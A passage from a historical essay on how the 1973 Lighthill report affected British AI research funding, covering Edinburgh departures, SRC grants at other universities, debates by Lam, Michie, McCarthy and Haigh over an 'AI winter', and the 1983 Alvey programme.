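Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore also moved to California in 1973, Boyer to SRI and Moore to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Edinburgh lost a great deal when they left, because they had just written a program that could prove theorems by mathematical induction without human help. They later developed it into one of the most important theorem provers in computer science. Boyer had come to Edinburgh as a visitor in 1971, and Moore finished his doctorate there in 1973. Both were Americans, so it would be odd to describe their return as a loss of British talent, though they might have stayed longer if there had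 been more money.

Other well-known researchers moved within Britain. Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex in 1974, Robert Kowalski moved to Imperial College London in 1975, and Patrick Hayes was at Essex by the mid-1970s. Stephen Salter, who had designed much of Freddy's hardware, became famous for his work on wave power at Edinburgh.

Six people in this group left the university from 1973 onwards. Three went to other British universities and three went overseas, only one of whom was British. These departures were a serious loss for Edinburgh, but they are much weaker evidence of a national exodus than Michie claimed.

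However, these are well-known researchers, and Michie was writing about "our young people". A professor such as Longuet-Higgins had a secure position and could choose where to go, but a junior researcher paid from a robotics grant would lose the job when the grant ended and might not appear in a history of the department. Michie gives no numbers or names for these junior researchers. He is probably right that some of them emigrated, because there were few other AI jobs in Britain, but "mass exodus" is his own description, and the better-documented departures from Edinburgh do not support it.

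The motives are also uncertain. Howe does not give money as the reason for any of these moves. He mentions Longuet-Higgins's departure together with the reorganisation, and Lighthill attributed it to the difficulties among the senior staff. Kowalski and Hayes may have wanted permanent university posts, which the cuts would have made scarcer in Edinburgh, but people also move for such posts when there are no cuts.

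### Lighthill's defence of the change

In October 1982 Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a new paper on AI research in Britain for the SRC's successor, the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC). SERC's chairman, John Kingman, wrote to Lighthill that month, and Lighthill replied on 17 November that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish".

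Lighthill credited "the atmosphere engendered by my Report", which he said had allowed the university to make satisfactory arrangements for its main AI work while Michie moved aside. He suggested that Kingman ask John Burnett, the university's principal, and added that Michael Swann, a former principal, had held the same view. This is second-hand evidence from a man defending his own advice, and it is useful mainly for showing how Lighthill thought the report had worked. By his account, it made it easier for the university to act against a powerful professor, though it contained no instructions for Edinburgh.

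The department's record partly supports him. Its leaders stopped fighting each other in public, it built up undergraduate teaching, and its few staff produced research that people used around the world. The end of the public fighting may have helped this research continue, but much of it had roots in the School that Lighthill's report had helped to discredit. Kowalski had laid some of the foundations of Prolog in Meltzer's group before 1973, and Howe had taken over his laboratory in 1970.

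Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer give better evidence of the department's condition than Lighthill's letter does. Needham had agreed with the report in 1973, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm it had done. Yet he and Swinnerton-Dyer recommended strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". They evidently thought the department was good enough to deserve more money but too small to do without it, so "flourish" is a generous word for how it was doing.

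Michie thought the old School had not needed a remedy. He called it a "research power-house" whose strength came from mixing ideas about computers and minds, and he asked of Lighthill's remedy, "Where was the sickness?" He had good evidence that the School was productive, since his department alone listed nearly 80 technical papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973, on subjects from programming languages to robotics.

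The partnership published a great deal, but Gregory, whom Michie praised as one of its best minds, had already resigned, and the remaining leaders were at odds. The School would probably have broken up even without the Lighthill report, though perhaps later and on terms more favourable to Michie.

Researchers from different fields continued to exchange ideas after 1974. In the new department, people who built reasoning programs still worked beside people who studied children, and the department supported a doctoral programme in cognitive science. Michie's complaint is more convincing when limited to his own project, the Freddy robot, which had needed psychologists, engineers and programmers working together under someone who could raise large sums. After 1974 the programmers were in one part of the university and Michie was in another, and neither had the money to start again on that scale.

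## What happened to AI funding in the rest of Britain

Many histories describe damage to AI research across the whole country, not only at Edinburgh. In their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that the British government used Lighthill's report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities, which they did not name. They added, without giving details, that oral tradition had a more colourful version involving political ambitions and personal animosities. Popular accounts, which often cite Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, go further and describe a complete dismantling of British AI, with survivors at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

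The claim is probably wrong as it stands, because the government did not choose which universities could study AI. The SRC decided on grant applications one at a time, and a separate body, the University Grants Committee, gave each university a block grant that paid for its lecturers. If the SRC had rejected every AI application, those lecturers would have kept their posts, though without research assistants or large computers. No general order to reject AI applications seems to have been found. The claim could still be roughly right about the money if a great many applications failed in the same few years.

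### Sussex, Essex and Aberdeen

Sussex gained people after the report. Longuet-Higgins moved there in 1974 as a Royal Society research professor, so his salary did not depend on the SRC. Around then, the philosophers Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman and the vision researcher Max Clowes were starting a programme in cognitive studies.

In the mid-1970s an SRC grant paid for POPEYE, a program by Sloman and colleagues that read words from dotted pictures of overlapping capital letters. It grouped dots into lines, lines into bars and bars into letters, working at all these levels at once so that a good guess at the word could help it find a bar it had missed. POPEYE had no industrial use, and its programmers cared more about how such a system could work than about matching laboratory data on human vision. By Lighthill's definitions it was close to category B, so the council cannot have applied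 his categories very strictly.

At Essex, where Patrick Hayes had moved from Edinburgh, Richard Bornat and Michael Brady wrote a program to read handwritten Fortran coding sheets, the gridded forms on which programmers wrote their code for a typist. The program used knowledge of Fortran to identify unclear characters. They published it in 1976, four years after Lighthill wrote that the recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach". Kowalski continued his work on logic programming at Imperial College from 1975. At least four universities, including Edinburgh, had active AI research when the government was supposedly supporting two.

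The Aberdeen group may have been a real loss to British AI. In the late 1960s, several years before Prolog, Michael Foster and Ted Elcock developed Absys, a language in which a programmer stated what had to be true and the computer worked out the steps. Elcock later moved to Canada, and Aberdeen hardly figures in accounts of British AI in the later 1970s. It is unclear whether the SRC refused the group money and, if so, whether it did so before or after Lighthill's report.

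### What the SRC still paid for

The council also supplied a DEC-10 for AI work. According to the Royal Society, Edinburgh and Sussex had both been pressing for money to buy expensive American computers before the report. Edinburgh had its machine by 1977, when Warren was publishing his work on the Prolog compiler. The computer was one of the main things Michie had asked for, though the council had by then ended the project he cared about most.

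No year-by-year series of SRC spending on AI, or of AI projects and posts, seems to exist for 1973 to 1982. One would be hard to construct because the council divided AI between two boards, and an official could reasonably have counted a program that understood English as computing, psychology or linguistics. In December 1975 the Labour MP Doug Hoyle asked how much each university had spent on research in each subject since 1969–70. The education secretary, Fred Mulley, replied that the information was not available, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament.

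AI researchers may also have found money scarce because science funding as a whole did not keep up with inflation. *Research and Development*, a parliamentary answer in Hansard from the same period, puts the research councils' spending, excluding social science, at £119.6 million in 1973–74 and a provisional £163.2 million in 1975–76. That is a rise of 36 per cent, but retail prices rose by nearly half over the same two years, so the councils could buy perhaps 5 to 10 per cent less. Estimated university research spending rose by 42 per cent, which was also below inflation.

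A squeeze of this size would have made new projects and posts harder to get, especially in a subject with few senior people on the committees, but it could not by itself have destroyed a field. It also cannot explain the end of the Freddy project, if Michie's date of February 1973 is right, because the worst inflation came later. It better explains the slow years that followed, when the council had less to spend and a well-known report suggested where to save.

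The SRC was still supporting AI at the end of the decade. In July 1979 the Conservative MP Ian Lloyd asked the government to encourage the council to re-evaluate AI research. According to Hansard (1979), the minister, Neil Macfarlane, answered that the council regularly assessed its support for AI and had recently begun reviewing existing work relevant to robotics. Macfarlane gave no sums and had reason to make a small programme sound well supported, but the council could not have assessed its support for AI if it had withdrawn all of it.

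In 1980 the SRC launched a £2.5 million industrial robotics programme that required universities and companies to work together, according to Hansard (1981). The Department of Industry also funded robotics, including £443,000 for an advisory service and £305,000 for a project on robots in foundries. Total spending was still modest. Hansard records that in March 1981 the industry minister, Kenneth Baker, told MPs that government support for robots from all sources came to about £1.3 million a year. It also records that by July he expected the department and the council to spend £1.5 million in 1981–82 and about £4 million a year by 1983–84, provided industry responded well.

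The robotics programme was consistent with Lighthill's advice, since he had favoured robots for factory assembly. When the council returned to robots, it treated them as factory equipment and took companies as partners. Freddy had not been factory equipment, but RAPT, which came out of the Freddy work, suited the new programme's aims.

### Lam's jury

Many researchers remembered a general freeze, even though the SRC kept paying for some AI. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, offered an explanation in *Lighthill 17 years on*, the 1990 article that prompted Michie's reply of the same year. Lam had served on a Research Requirements Board, one of the committees that advised the government on industrial research, and was called for jury service during the same period. He found that members of both groups were honest and well-meaning but did not spontaneously form a view on a proposition put to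 them. They sat in awkward silence until one person said something definite, such as that a policeman was a liar, and were grateful for it. They then sharpened that opinion through discussion and based their decision on it.

Lam thought most of the people in the scientific establishment whom Lighthill's report influenced had not read it. They knew only that an eminent mathematician was against AI, and that was enough to turn them against an AI project when they had to choose between it and something else. Lam wrote that their decisions would otherwise have remained "somewhat random", but the report tilted them towards "a flop rather than a flip". The report's text, he concluded, did not justify the shadow it cast over AI as a single field in the 1970s.

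This would explain how a report that praised parts of categories A and C could have hurt researchers in both, and why no order has turned up, since a committee that leans slightly against a subject does not need one. But Lam was reasoning by analogy and did not claim to have watched an SRC committee discuss AI. The council's computing specialists also had their own view of the field, having recommended more money for machine intelligence in 1972. His account fits the higher boards better, where people from other sciences had to compare AI with subjects they knew.

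Lam also judged more of Lighthill's predictions right than wrong. Machines could now read print, as Lighthill had expected, but mostly not handwriting, and nobody had yet brought a system for continuous speech to market. Lighthill had been too pessimistic about machine translation. The European Commission used Systran, whose output needed editing but conveyed the meaning well enough, though Lam noted that the system owed little to AI. Lighthill had also failed to foresee the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s. Lam argued from this record that the report had not stunted AI, because research was going on all over the world and would have produced the field's results somewhere if they had been within reach.

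### The replies of 1990

Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, answered that this was no comfort to Britain. He argued that starving a young field of funds in one country might not harm it in America or Japan, but Lighthill had meant his advice to benefit British science, and in 1973 Britain produced a substantial share of the world's best AI work. This is a good answer to Lam's argument, but it does not establish how much British work the report prevented.

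Michie also objected to Lam's description of asking an expert for an opinion as a British habit, writing that the British habit was to ask an expert in some other field. He contrasted this with the American decision to stop funding machine translation in 1966, which followed the advice of a committee under a research director of Bell Laboratories with deep knowledge of the technology. Even researchers who thought that committee was wrong could not think it ignorant.

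In his rejoinder, Lam defended the use of outsiders. He wrote that officials have to get advice from somewhere, and that the insiders are the people asking for the money. He had known of evaluations by people who had taken part in the programme. He thought it was impossible to test whether AI would have thrived in Britain without Lighthill.

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, also raised the size of the field in her exchange with Lam in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*. She pointed out that her university had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and more than six times as many in physics. She was more surprised by how much progress AI had made than depressed by how little. Lam replied that molecular biology had attracted its followers by delivering results, and he defied anyone to blame the "Lighthill winter" for AI's failure to do the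 same.

Her figures come from one university in 1990, but they also matter for the 1970s. In a field with a few dozen senior people, a handful of refused grants could look like a national collapse to those involved but barely show up in the council's accounts. Training researchers also takes years, so a short interruption in funding could keep the field small long after the money returned.

John McCarthy, who had debated Lighthill on television, was less worried than Michie about the damage to AI. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, a draft of his reply to Lam, McCarthy (1990) wrote that the report probably did little harm "except to the British competitive position". He objected mainly to Lighthill's categories, which Lam had also used. In his view, AI had developed as a branch of applied mathematics and computer science that studied what information and reasoning a system needs to achieve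 goals in the everyday world, and the categories left almost no room for this work.

McCarthy also described an exchange from the debate that the BBC did not broadcast. Lighthill had argued that if category B were any good, it would have had more practical success by then. McCarthy replied that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject was turbulence, answered that it was time to give up on that too. His colleagues did not, and by McCarthy's account they made considerable advances. McCarthy regretted that the BBC left this out, because viewers could have seen how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

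### Was there an AI winter?

In 1990, Michie wrote about the people who had stayed in Britain through the "AI winter". Lam noticed that an American newsletter used the same phrase that summer about companies whose AI products had sold badly. Later writers used it to describe the whole field from 1974 to 1980.

The historian Thomas Haigh rejected the idea that AI went through a winter in the 1970s in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023). He found that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by about 23 per cent a year after 1973, in what are supposed to have been the worst years, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily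 more common in English-language books during the 1970s. In a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he dated the real winter to the late 1980s.

Neither measure is strong evidence about Britain. SIGART belonged to an American society, and anyone interested could join without having a research grant. A British researcher who had lost a grant might have joined to look for a job abroad. Haigh did not examine British funding. He accepted that the SRC withdrew support from Michie's laboratory, but doubted that the attack on one laboratory had caused an international collapse. American funding had separate troubles because Congress restricted the Pentagon's research agency to work with a direct military use. McCarthy, too, blamed this kind of restriction for a turn towards short-term projects in the United States.

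One of Haigh's arguments does apply to Britain. He points out that the famous laboratories were hit hardest by the cuts, and their members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Michie had run the most expensive British project and lost it, and he wrote about the winter more vividly than anyone else. A lecturer at Essex or Sussex with one small grant may have experienced the decade differently. "Winter" is a fair word for Edinburgh robotics after 1973, but too strong for logic programming, where researchers did some of their best work in those years. The evidence suggests that British AI as a whole was a small field that grew slowly and had trouble getting money, partly because of its reputation.

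### Japan and the Alvey programme

The change came from abroad in October 1981, when Japanese planners presented the Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo. They proposed to spend ten years building computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The computers would be based on logic programming, which Kowalski and others had developed in Edinburgh. British officials and companies now had to consider that Japan might use British ideas to take the lead in computing.

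In their October 1982 review for the SERC, Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer called Lighthill's report "right for its day". Needham had sided with Lighthill, so he was partly judging his own earlier position. But the phrase was also a polite way to set the report aside, letting the council change its policy without admitting that the old one had been a mistake.

A government committee under John Alvey of British Telecom had meanwhile proposed a much larger programme. Georghiou, who co-wrote its official evaluation, describes the programme in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) as a response to Japan's strengths and investment in computer science. The government launched the Alvey programme in 1983 with £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it public money and the rest to come from industry. The public share was about £40 million a year, ten times what Baker had hoped to spend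 on robotics by then. Much of the money was for microchips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers. AI was funded under a fourth heading, "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" (IKBS).

Michie thought that officials and their academic advisers had invented this name to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He suggested cautiously that it let them pay for adventurous computer science while avoiding anything that resembled category B. Work on planning could be presented as operations research, and logic programming could be described without mentioning AI. Machine learning had no such alternative label, and by his account it had to rely largely on individuals and companies.

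He offered no document in support, and there is a more ordinary explanation. American researchers already used "knowledge-based" for programs that relied on a store of expert knowledge, the kind companies wanted to buy in 1983. Michie also had a stake in machine learning, having worked on it for years. Still, his suspicion is plausible. If Lam was right about the committees, the name of the field had a worse reputation than the work did, and an official who wanted the programme approved would have had good reason to choose another. Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence kept the old name and still expanded with Alvey money.
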